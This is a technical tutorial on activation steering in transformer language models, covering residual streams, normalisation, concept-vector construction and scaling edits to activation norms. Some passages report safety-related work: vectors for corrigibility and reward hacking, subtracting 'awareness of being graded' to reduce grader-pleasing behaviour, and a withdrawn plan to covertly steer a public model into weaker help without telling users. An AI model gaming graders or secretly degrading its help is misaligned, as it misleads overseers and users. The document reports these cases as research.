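# Adding and subtracting concept vectors in a transformer's residual stream, with edits scaled to the activation norm

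## Hidden states, layers and next-token probabilities

Activation addition, often called steering in the literature, changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. A language model computes its next word from long lists of numbers, and some directions in the space of those numbers correspond to concepts such as joy, Paris or flattery. Adding a multiple of such a direction while the model runs makes the concept more likely to appear in the text, and subtracting it is meant to make the concept less likely. Choosing how much to add is harder than the addition itself, because the same amount can be negligible at one point in the network and overwhelming at another.

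### From a token to a prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. They take text and output a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The first activation-addition experiments used GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model. Given the prompt "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL first looks up an embedding for each token, a learned list of 1,600 numbers. That list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector that every later layer reads and adds to.

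Forty-eight blocks follow, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "because" comes to carry something about "hate". The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Both parts take a normalised copy of the stream as input and add their output to the stream itself:

h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

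The value of the stream at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, written h, or an activation.

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state h without overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, a channel that does no processing of its own. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Activation addition depends on this structure because it adds an outside vector to the sum in the same way that a layer adds its output.

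After the last block the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a logit, an unnormalised score, for each candidate next token. Softmax turns the logits y into probabilities p:

p(z) = exp(y_z) / Σ exp(y_k), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Raising the second logit by 1 would change them to about 47, 47 and 6. The first token would lose 20 points even though its logit stayed the same, because probabilities must sum to one. A fall in a token's probability therefore doesn't prove that an edit changed that token's logit. Ratios of probabilities are simpler, because adding 1 to one token's logit multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by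 e, about 2.7. Once the probabilities are computed, the sampling program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

### Why the size of an edit is relative

The normalisation step determines how large an edit has to be. GPT-2 has the original version, LayerNorm, which Ba and colleagues introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016):

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

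Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d numbers in x. The learned vectors γ and β scale and shift each coordinate, ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Llama, Mistral and Qwen have a simpler version, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). This is RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, and it drops both the mean and the shift:

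RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Multiplying x by ten also multiplies RMS(x) by ten, so the RMSNorm output stays the same. Ba and colleagues show the same invariance for LayerNorm when a single input is rescaled. Geometrically, RMS(x) is the Euclidean length of x divided by √d, so x / RMS(x) always lies on a sphere of radius √d. Multiplying by γ stretches that sphere into a fixed ellipsoid, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that every RMSNorm output lies on it. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives a matching result for LayerNorm, bounding each normalised token independently of the input's scale.

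Now add a vector αv to a hidden state h whose length, the activation norm, is r. Write ĥ and v̂ for the two vectors scaled to length 1, and c for the length of αv divided by r. Dividing top and bottom by r gives

RMSNorm(h + αv) = γ ⊙ √d · (ĥ + c v̂) / ‖ĥ + c v̂‖

The next block's input depends on the two directions and on the relative strength c, not on the absolute size of the edit. For a stream with 1,600 dimensions, √d is 40. Ignoring γ, if an edit of length 50 is at right angles to h, the normalised vector has a component along the concept of 17.9 when h has length 100 and 2.0 when h has length 1,000. The same edit therefore has about a ninth of the effect on the next block's input when h is ten times longer.

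The argument also holds for LayerNorm once the mean of each vector is subtracted from it, which removes any part of the edit that is equal in all coordinates. In either case, c changes after the edit because later blocks keep adding to the stream and change its norm. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that norms vary across layers and architectures, so a coefficient that works in one layer or architecture may not work in another.

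### Concepts as directions

Normalisation also gives a reason to look for concepts in the direction of a hidden state. A network that stored the amount of joy in the length of h would lose most of that information at the next block's input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this among the arguments for the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* compares probes, small classifiers for detecting a concept, on the raw hidden state, on the hidden state scaled to length 1 and on the length alone. The results give some direct evidence that direction is the main carrier of concept information.

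The idea predates transformers. In 2013 researchers found that the embedding of "king" minus that of "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such regularities can be fragile. One well-known set of word embeddings scored 75 per cent on one analogy test and under 30 per cent on a larger one.

The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept, but the survey lists good counterexamples. Days of the week and months of the year lie on a circle in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in several models. On a circle, no single vector can represent "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The weak form covers only some concepts and is almost impossible to refute, because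 any counterexample can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues prefer claims about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In a 2023 experiment that the survey recounts, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small GPT that had learned to predict Othello moves. The probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when classifying stones as white or black, but 99 per cent when classifying them as "my stone" or "your stone". The hidden states did represent the board, but by whose stone was on each square rather than by its colour. Training data also seem to matter. Merullo and colleagues found linear relations in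 GPT-J and OLMo 7B for pairs that often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones such as company and chief executive.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but it can succeed even if no later layer uses that information. Testing whether the model uses a direction requires changing the hidden state along it and observing the output, so activation addition tests the hypothesis as well as applying it. The result can mislead if the vector also contains other features. Models represent more features in the residual stream than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a finite set of examples may pick up other factors that happened to vary with the concept.

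*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong claim almost certainly false for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range. Activation addition requires only that this approximation hold for the concept being added or subtracted.

### The basic edit

In symbols, the edit is

h′ = h + αv

The concept vector v has the same dimension as h. It usually comes from the difference between hidden states on texts with the concept and texts without it. The raw coefficient α is positive to add the concept and negative to subtract it. The program replaces h with h′ at a chosen layer and chosen token positions, then continues the forward pass (the computation from prompt to logits).

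The added vector reaches the logits by two routes. It travels down the residual stream to the final normalisation and the unembedding, where it raises some tokens directly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, multiplied emotion vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens these were; for "desperate" they included "urgent" and "bankrupt". The edit also alters the input of every later block, and so what those blocks add. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, put both routes into one expression, with W for the unembedding matrix:

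y(α) = W · Norm(h + αv + R(α))

R(α) is everything the edit does not contribute directly. The later blocks normalise their inputs, so R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. A very large edit therefore erases the influence of the prompt.

A prompt also works through the residual stream, but only at the input, and only with whole tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Activation addition can add a vector at any layer, scaled by any real coefficient, including fractions and negative numbers. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on examples, and the change stays until somebody undoes it, whereas an activation edit ends when the program stops adding the vector. However, adding the same vector at every position has the same effect as giving the layer an extra bias term, a constant that ordinary training could have learned. Activation addition requires access to the running model's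 internals, which the customer of a commercial chatbot does not have.

### From GPT-2-XL to production models

The method builds on work in image generation, where adding a vector could make a face smile, and on language-model experiments from 2020 and 2022 that used a separate classifier or gradient descent to find their edits. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found a vector without optimisation. They ran GPT-2-XL on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first, and added a multiple of the difference to a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful" instead of an insult. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2 per cent without it. The gains were smaller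 on a harder task. On prompts that tend to draw out abuse, a vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 for Meta's OPT model, and only from 0.114 to 0.108 for the newer Llama 3 8B.

One pair of prompts is too little to base a concept vector on. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Rimsky and colleagues averaged the difference over many contrasting prompts in 2024, and Chen and colleagues automated prompt writing in 2025 for what they called persona vectors. The way researchers report strength also changed. Turner and colleagues gave the raw coefficient, typically below 15 in magnitude, which is hard to interpret without the lengths of the vector and the hidden state.

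By 2026 researchers had applied the method to production models. Sofroniew and colleagues, at Anthropic, edited Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stated every strength relative to the average norm of the residual stream at the edited layer. Adding a "blissful" vector to the description of an activity, at strength 0.5 over a range of middle layers, raised that activity's Elo score, a rating computed from the model's choices between pairs, by 212 points on average. A "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described subtracting vectors for awareness of being graded at all layers of a version of Mythos 5, at a strength low enough that the loss of output quality was negligible. The edited model did less of what graders appeared to reward, such as flagging minor decisions as judgment calls.

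Anthropic also planned to steer a model in public use. The first version of the same document, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed steering vectors among the methods for making Fable 5 less effective at helping with frontier model development, without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). After an outcry from researchers, the company withdrew them within 48 hours, and it now openly sends such requests to a weaker model.

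### The order of the work

Each step in an activation edit uses the result of the previous step, but experimenters often revisit an earlier choice when a late step gives a poor result.

1. Build the concept vector from texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible.
2. Measure the activation norm at the layers under consideration.
3. Set the length of the edit as a fraction of that norm, and work out the raw coefficient from it.
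4. Choose the layers and token positions.
5. Pick the sign. Subtraction needs separate testing, because a vector that adds a concept well may remove it badly.
6. Compare next-token probabilities with and without the edit on the same prompts.
7. Rule out false effects, for instance by adding a random vector of the same length.
8. Search for a strength that shifts the concept and leaves the model's predictions on ordinary text close to what they were. The layer, sign and strength that come out of this search are the operating point.

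## Building the concept vector

The concept vector includes whatever differs between the texts with the concept and the texts without it, so most of the work is choosing the texts.

### One contrasting pair

Turner and colleagues built their concept vector from "Love" and "Hate" with two forward passes. They padded the shorter prompt until both had the same number of tokens, stored the hidden states at one layer, and subtracted them position by position, without averaging. The result was one vector per token position, and they added this sequence to a new prompt's hidden states from a chosen position onwards.

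"Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, spelling, frequency and the phrases they tend to begin. A single subtraction cannot separate these differences. Longer prompts hold more constant. For weddings, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly".

### The mean difference over many pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, objected that single-pair vectors worked for some behaviours and not others, and replaced the one pair with hundreds. (The version published in 2024 gives the first author's name as Rimsky.) Each pair is one multiple-choice question, used twice. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it, one question asks whether the model consents to speaking in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B)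 for no. One copy of the prompt ends in the letter that shows the behaviour, the other in the letter that doesn't. The program reads the hidden state at that letter, subtracts, and averages over all n questions:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(qᵢ, answer with the behaviour) − h(qᵢ, answer without it)]

Every token before the letter is the same in both copies, so the question's contribution largely cancels. The letter's contribution doesn't cancel if "A" always marks the answer that shows the behaviour, so experimenters randomise the order of the options. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, the points always separated by letter. From about a third of the way through the layers, they also separated by behaviour, as one would expect if the dataset captures the behaviour.

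Each question supplies one hidden state to each group, so the mean of the differences equals the mean of the first group minus the mean of the second. Pairing helps because it makes the two groups alike in everything except the behaviour. Groups without pairs have to be matched some other way, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses instructions to do this. For each of 240 character traits, a language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, each with one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The trait vector is the mean hidden state over all response tokens under the encouraging prompts, minus the same mean under the discouraging ones.

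Methods that average over whole texts differ in how much weight they give longer texts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) pools all response tokens into one average, so a 900-token response has nine times the weight of a 100-token one. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) averages within each story, leaving out its first 50 tokens, and then averages over stories, so each story has equal weight.

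### What the length of the vector measures

In a toy model, each hidden state has three coordinates. The first increases with the joy a text expresses, the second with how much it discusses cooking, and the third is always 10.

- Joyful texts: (3, 1, 10) and (5, 3, 10), with mean (4, 2, 10)
- Neutral texts: (0, 1, 10) and (2, 3, 10), with mean (1, 2, 10)
- Difference of means: v = (3, 0, 0)

Cooking cancels because it appears equally in both groups, and the third coordinate cancels because it never changes. The vector v has length 3, which is the distance between the centres of the two groups. Adding v with a raw coefficient of 1 moves the neutral centre onto the joyful one.

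Scaling v to length 1 gives (1, 0, 0), which keeps the direction but discards the size of the gap between the groups. A second concept whose groups lay only 0.3 apart would also give a vector of length 1, and an edit of length 3 along it would cover ten gaps instead of one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, leave their vectors unscaled for this reason, so that the data determine the baseline size. Scherbakov and colleagues scale to length 1 and then multiply by the layer's average activation norm, which makes strengths comparable across layers and models. Storing the raw length with the scaled vector adds only one number and allows either method to be used later.

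The raw length also contains sampling noise. With n examples per group, the expected squared length of the difference is

g² + s/n

where g is the true gap and s is the variance of the two groups, summed over all dimensions. Two vectors from separate samples then have a cosine of roughly 1 / (1 + s/(n g²)). (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Scherbakov and colleagues measured this agreement in three models. With 8 stories per group it was only 0.39 to 0.47, and with 128 it was 0.91 to 0.93. Fitting the formula to the 8-story figures predicts 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, so sampling noise alone can explain the disagreement. It also implies that a vector from 8 stories is about one and a half times as long as the true gap.

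The 8-story vectors already ranked an unseen story with the concept above one without it 81 to 93 per cent of the time, so good ranking is weak evidence that the direction has settled. Vectors built from two halves of the full set of 1,000 stories agreed at 0.994 or better.

### One concept against the average of many

Some concepts have no natural opposite. Averaging hidden states on science-fiction stories and subtracting nothing works badly, because hidden states share a large constant part. In the toy model, the joyful mean (4, 2, 10) has a cosine of 0.37 with the joy axis and 0.91 with the constant one. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write a hidden state on the target texts as

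xᵢ = αᵢ f + b + noise

where f represents the concept and b is the offset common to all text. They estimate b by averaging hidden states over a sample of general training text, and subtract it.

Without mean-centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sport in GPT-2-XL all pointed to the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With it, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector to "victorious". In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, mean-centring raised average accuracy on six simple tasks from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent at one layer, though it didn't help at every layer. Postmus and Abreu (2024) found in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* that the gain varied a lot by task. Accuracy rose from 32 to 64 per cent at naming a country's capital, but only from 93 to 95 per cent at capitalising words.

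A narrower baseline removes more than the general offset. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}", reads the hidden state at the last token before the reply, and subtracts the mean hidden state over the same prompt with other words. This also removes the effect of the request and the chat format. Fonseca Rivera and Africa do the same with a baseline of 152 neutral words.

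Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the hidden states within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. Because every emotion had the same mix of topics, the subtraction should largely remove the effects of topic, as well as those of short-story style.

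A concept vector's meaning depends on the baseline subtracted to build it. Joy minus sadness gives a direction from sad texts to joyful ones. Joy minus the average emotion leaves out whatever joy shares with anger and fear, while joy minus neutral text keeps it. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore define each direction by a pair, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). Lindsey notes that a vector built with many other words as the baseline has no obvious meaning when reversed, which matters when subtracting a concept.

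### How unwanted content gets in

Suppose the joyful texts in the toy model come mostly from a cooking site and have activations (3, 5, 10) and (5, 7, 10), with mean (4, 6, 10). If the neutral texts are unchanged, the difference in means is now (3, 4, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with joy and 0.8 with cooking. Its length is 5, compared with 3 for the clean vector, and an edit along it adds more cooking than joy.

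Hiramatsu and colleagues found a case of this in a vector for unsafe behaviour. They subtracted hidden states on safe exchanges from those on the most unsafe ones, then decomposed the result with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks vectors into reusable parts. Some of the parts related to refusing requests. Removing them from the vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way, so they had been affecting the output.

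A concept vector can also encode answer labels. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to represent sound reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another. If the model's mistakes fall mostly on items whose right answer is "contradiction", subtracting failures from successes is close to subtracting "contradiction" items from "entailment" items, and the vector mainly represents a preference for one answer. The remedies include balancing the answers within both groups and swapping the labels in the prompt template.

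Balancing the answer labels doesn't always remove their influence on the vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised the A/B and Yes/No labels when they extracted vectors from 40 datasets. The vectors still moved the model more when the desired answer had a particular label, and that label varied by dataset.

The best protection is to match the texts closely from the start. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) builds a vector that shifts a model's guess from "treasury" to "bank", using two prompts in which the model must name the word suggested by four clues. The clues are money, finance, teller and account in one prompt, and money, finance, bonds and reserve in the other. The shared clues keep the subject the same, so the difference should come from the other two in each prompt. Scherbakov and colleagues matched stories by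 having a language model write a common setup first and then two versions of what followed. The 2,000 stories for each pair of concepts cost about 48 cents.

An experimenter can also check the pairs before steering by comparing the directions of their individual differences. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering works better when these directions are similar. If they vary widely, the mean difference may not correspond to any one concept.

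Another choice is how to compute a direction from the hidden states. Fonseca Rivera and Africa compared several methods on the same kind of data. The direction from a logistic-regression probe had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the difference of means. The first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variation and need not be related to the concept, reached only 0.29.

### Contrastive Covariance Steering

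When the texts are already fixed, an experimenter can try to clean the vector afterwards. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, do so by comparing the target concept with several others. They average the hidden states over the tokens of each text. Let μ_t be the mean for the target concept and μ_G the mean of all the concept means. The scatter of a concept c is the matrix

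S_c = average over its texts of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ

For any direction w of length 1, wᵀS_c w is the mean squared distance of the concept's texts from the common centre, measured along w. The method subtracts the scatter of the m other concepts from that of the target, with a weight r:

A_t = S_t − (r/m) Σ S_c

The leading eigenvectors of A_t are the directions along which the target's texts lie far from the centre while the other concepts' texts stay near it. The first k of them become the columns of a matrix W_t, and the concept vector is

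v_t = W_t W_tᵀ (μ_t − μ_G)

This keeps the part of the difference that lies in those k directions and drops the rest.

In the cooking example, suppose the difference from the centre is (3, 4) on the joy and cooking axes, and the joyful texts have a variance of 1 around their own mean on each axis. Suppose also that the other concepts have a mean squared distance of 1 along joy and 20 along cooking. With k = 1, the cosine with cooking falls from 0.8 to 0.53 when r = 1, and to 0.07 when r = 10. A small r lowers the cosine less because the target's own shift towards cooking favours keeping that direction.

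Xenos and colleagues tested this by planting a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with open-ended concepts, sorted the instructions into five topics, and drew about 90 per cent of the examples from one topic. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and combine concept, relevance and fluency, so a low mark on any of them lowers the total. The skewed data cut the score of the unprojected vector, μ_t − μ_G, from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected vector scored 0.543 on the same data, 12 per cent below its score on balanced data. The cosine with the planted topic was 0.849 without projection and 0.071 with it. Deleting the topic direction scored 0.583, but that requires knowing the topic.

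The projection needs no topic labels because the other concepts' texts vary in topic. A confound that did not vary among those texts would add nothing to the scatter that the method subtracts, so the projection could leave it in the concept vector.

The main comparison covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in four domains. For the methods that add a vector, Xenos and colleagues set each edit as a fraction of the edited token's norm. Contrastive Covariance Steering beat six other activation methods in all 12 combinations. These are some of the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

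| | TruthfulQA (0–100) | AxBench (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting the model with a short instruction to work the concept into its response still outperformed the projected vector on AxBench in all three models. The projected vector did better than prompting in the other three domains, though by only half a point on personality in Qwen3-8B.

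Some of the method's lead comes from tuning k and r for each concept, but it still won 10 of the 12 comparisons with both fixed at one setting. Projection also improved an ordinary difference-of-means vector by 0.28 to 0.36 points on AxBench, and five to ten comparison concepts were enough for most of that gain. For a concept about dates in computer code, the tokens closest to the projected vector in Qwen3-8B were pieces of date-handling code, while those closest to the ordinary vector were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests".

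### Projecting out neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues cleaned their emotion vectors with a simpler projection. Content unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the readings along the raw vectors. They therefore collected hidden states on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the top principal components, enough of them to cover half of the variance. With these as the columns of U, the cleaned vector is

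v′ = v − U Uᵀ v

Contrastive Covariance Steering selects directions to keep. This method instead deletes directions, which it finds using only neutral text. It assumes that the main differences among neutral texts have little to do with emotion. Deleting those directions also removes any part of the emotion that lies along them.

Projection gave a modest gain by smoothing some of the fluctuation from token to token. The raw vectors gave the same qualitative findings, perhaps because matching the topics and subtracting the mean had already removed much of the unwanted content. On the original stories, the cleaned vectors responded most strongly where the text expressed or implied the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues still thought some confounds from the dataset probably remained.

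## Measuring activation norms and setting the strength

Hidden states are far longer in some models than in others, so an edit that barely registers in one model can overwhelm another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average activation norm at one layer in each of three chat models and chose the range of their edits to suit it:

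| Model | Layer | Average norm | Longest edit in the main sweep | Longest edit ÷ average norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 772 | 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 35 | 10 | 0.29 |

An edit of length 10 is 29 per cent of the average hidden-state norm in the Llama model and 0.6 per cent in the Qwen model. The number of parameters does not predict the norm, since the largest of the three models has by far the smallest.

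Models can differ this much because each block normalises its input, so the overall scale of the stream matters little and nothing in the forward pass makes separately trained models converge on the same scale. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that this normalisation also lets a single coordinate grow very large without much changing what the next block computes.

### Growth with depth

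Norms also tend to rise from layer to layer, because every block adds to the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the simplest case, in which L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1. The expected squared length of the sum is L, so the norm is about √L, which is 2 after four layers and 4 after sixteen. Later layers must then write longer vectors to have the same influence on the stream, which makes the norm grow even faster. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that growth is roughly linear when the layers' outputs point the same way as the stream, as they do early in training.

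In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the activation norm grows close to linearly with depth. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, ran the model on the opening lines of *Moby Dick* and found that the average norm at each layer was of the same order as the layer number. If we take the norm to equal the layer number, an edit of length 8.5 is 85 per cent of the norm at layer 10, 43 per cent at layer 20 and 28 per cent at layer 30.

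The rise can also be abrupt. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives norms of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model. Experimenters should therefore measure the norm exactly where they will apply the edit, because a measurement from one or two layers away could be wrong by a factor of two.

Some newer architectures are built to limit the growth of the norm. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several methods, including scaling down each block's normalised input and normalising its output a second time. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the stream by the square root of the number of attention and feed-forward parts that have written to it so far. If their outputs are independent and equally large, this keeps the norm constant. In practice, the norm in Beam's early layers could still be quite small, so the experimenter has to measure it even in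 this model.

### The first token

In many models, one token, usually the first, has a hidden state with a far larger norm than the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) traced this to a few coordinates with extreme values. In LLaMA2-7B, these values first appear in the output of layer 2, on the starting token and one other.

According to *House of Cards* (2024), these extreme values sit at the starting position or on delimiters such as punctuation, depending on the model, and always in the same few coordinates. They appear after several early layers and shrink near the last. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which studies mainly Llama and Qwen models, reports that they often exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they emerge within one layer, rather than gradually, and then keep a stable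 direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to one coordinate of the input to a single feed-forward part. Once that coordinate passes a threshold, the token's hidden state becomes huge.

These tokens also receive a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens, a pattern known as an attention sink. The norm of the first token's activation distorts any average that includes it, and an edit that changes the activation's direction could affect every token that attends to the first token.

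### Which tokens to average over

The average norm depends strongly on which tokens are included. For the Qwen model used by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, it was 1,577 over all tokens of six prompts, including the chat template, but only about 840 over the completions, the text that the model generates. An edit of length 1,000 is therefore 0.63 times the prompt average and 1.19 times the completion average.

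The difference shows up in the length of the edited hidden state. If the edit is at right angles to h, Pythagoras gives

‖h + edit‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + c²)

The norm should rise by 18 per cent with c = 0.63 and by about 55 per cent with c = 1.19. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a rise of 57 per cent, which they attribute to the lower norm of the completion tokens.

That explanation is probably incomplete, because they computed the rise at each token and then averaged it over the prompt. Most prompt tokens must also have norms far below 1,577, with a few very large norms pulling up the average. For example, if the first token in a 25-token prompt has a norm of 19,300 and the other 24 have a norm of 840, the average norm is about 1,580. The first token would hardly affect the average rise, in which each token counts equally. The median norm is 840, which is a much better guide to the edit's effect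 on an ordinary token.

The same effect may explain why two estimates of the activation norm in Llama 3.1 8B differ. At layer 19, Louapre's rule of thumb gives roughly 19, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found 35. The two averages also come from different texts, and only one is known to include chat-template tokens.

It is safest to average the norm over the kind of token that the edit will change. For an edit to generated text, the experimenter can run the unedited model on typical prompts and measure the tokens of its answers. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* supports measuring generated and prompt tokens separately. At a fixed layer, the norms of generated tokens are nearly constant across positions in most instruction-tuned models, whereas the norms of prompt tokens depend strongly on position. Norms vary more in Gemma models, which the paper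 attributes to their additional normalisation after each block. For an edit to the prompt, the experimenter should exclude the first token and any others with extreme norms, or use the median.

The sample doesn't have to be large, and including the wrong tokens is a much bigger risk than including too few. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the norm at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in eight models. From the fourth layer on, the standard deviation was at most 8.5 per cent of the mean in the four models used for its main experiments, and at most 14.6 per cent in all eight. If the standard deviation is 8.5 per cent of the mean, averaging over 100 independent tokens gives a standard error below 1 per cent of the mean.

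### Raw coefficients and fractions of the norm

The simplest way to set the strength is to choose a raw coefficient:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α is enough to reproduce an edit exactly if the model, layer and vector v are the same. It is of little use in other settings, because the length of the edit is α times the length of v, and the edit's effect also depends on the length of the activation h.

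*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that, under one protocol, the working coefficients were 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model. This gap is more likely due to a difference in activation norm than to the paper's main explanation, a difference in the length of the two models' stored feature vectors. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's measurements, the Gemma norm was 22 times the Llama norm. The paper's formula divides each vector by its own length before multiplying by the coefficient, so differences in vector length cancel out.

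The second rule sets the edit as a fraction of the layer's average norm, r:

h′ = h + c r v̂

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses this rule to add concepts such as Paris, first scaling the concept vector to length 1. Scaling both the vector to length 1 and the edit to the activation norm makes the edit's length the same known fraction of that norm in every model. Otherwise that fraction varies unpredictably with the vector and the model, which can create a false trend with model size.

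Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, runs the experiments with the raw coefficient, α, but also reports the relative strength. At each layer, Raj rescales the vectors for seven behaviours to their average length, m, so that a given α produces an edit of the same length for each behaviour. The relative strength is then |α|m/r. To compare layers fairly, Raj fixes the relative strength at 0.20 and sets α = 0.20 r/m.

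An edit scaled to the layer's average norm is easy to implement because it adds the same vector at every token. However, its relative strength equals r only at tokens with average norm. A token with half the average norm receives twice the intended relative strength, and a first token with a very large norm receives almost none.

The third rule avoids this by using each token's own norm:

h′ = h + c ‖h‖ v̂

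Xenos and colleagues applied this rule to four kinds of concept vector, using the same code and varying c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so that any difference in the results came from the vectors. The rule requires no calibration data. It also follows most directly from how normalisation works, because it sets c itself at every token.

The drawback of scaling the edit to each token's norm is that the first token receives a very large edit. With c = 0.5, a hidden state of length 19,300 receives a vector of length 9,650, which can change its direction as much as any other token's. A fixed edit of length 420 would barely change it, so the fixed edit is safer if the sink token's direction matters to the rest of the model. Editing only generated tokens avoids the problem.

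On generated tokens, the two rules usually give similar results. For example, if the norm has a standard deviation of 8.5 per cent of its mean, an edit set at 0.5 of the layer average is between 0.46 and 0.55 of the token's own norm for tokens within one standard deviation of the mean.

### Strengths taken from examples

A fraction of the norm measures the edit's size relative to the whole hidden state, but not relative to the differences that the concept normally makes. Three other rules use those differences.

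The first counts in gaps between the group of texts with the concept and the group without it. If g is the distance between the two group means, an edit of k gaps is

h′ = h + k g v̂

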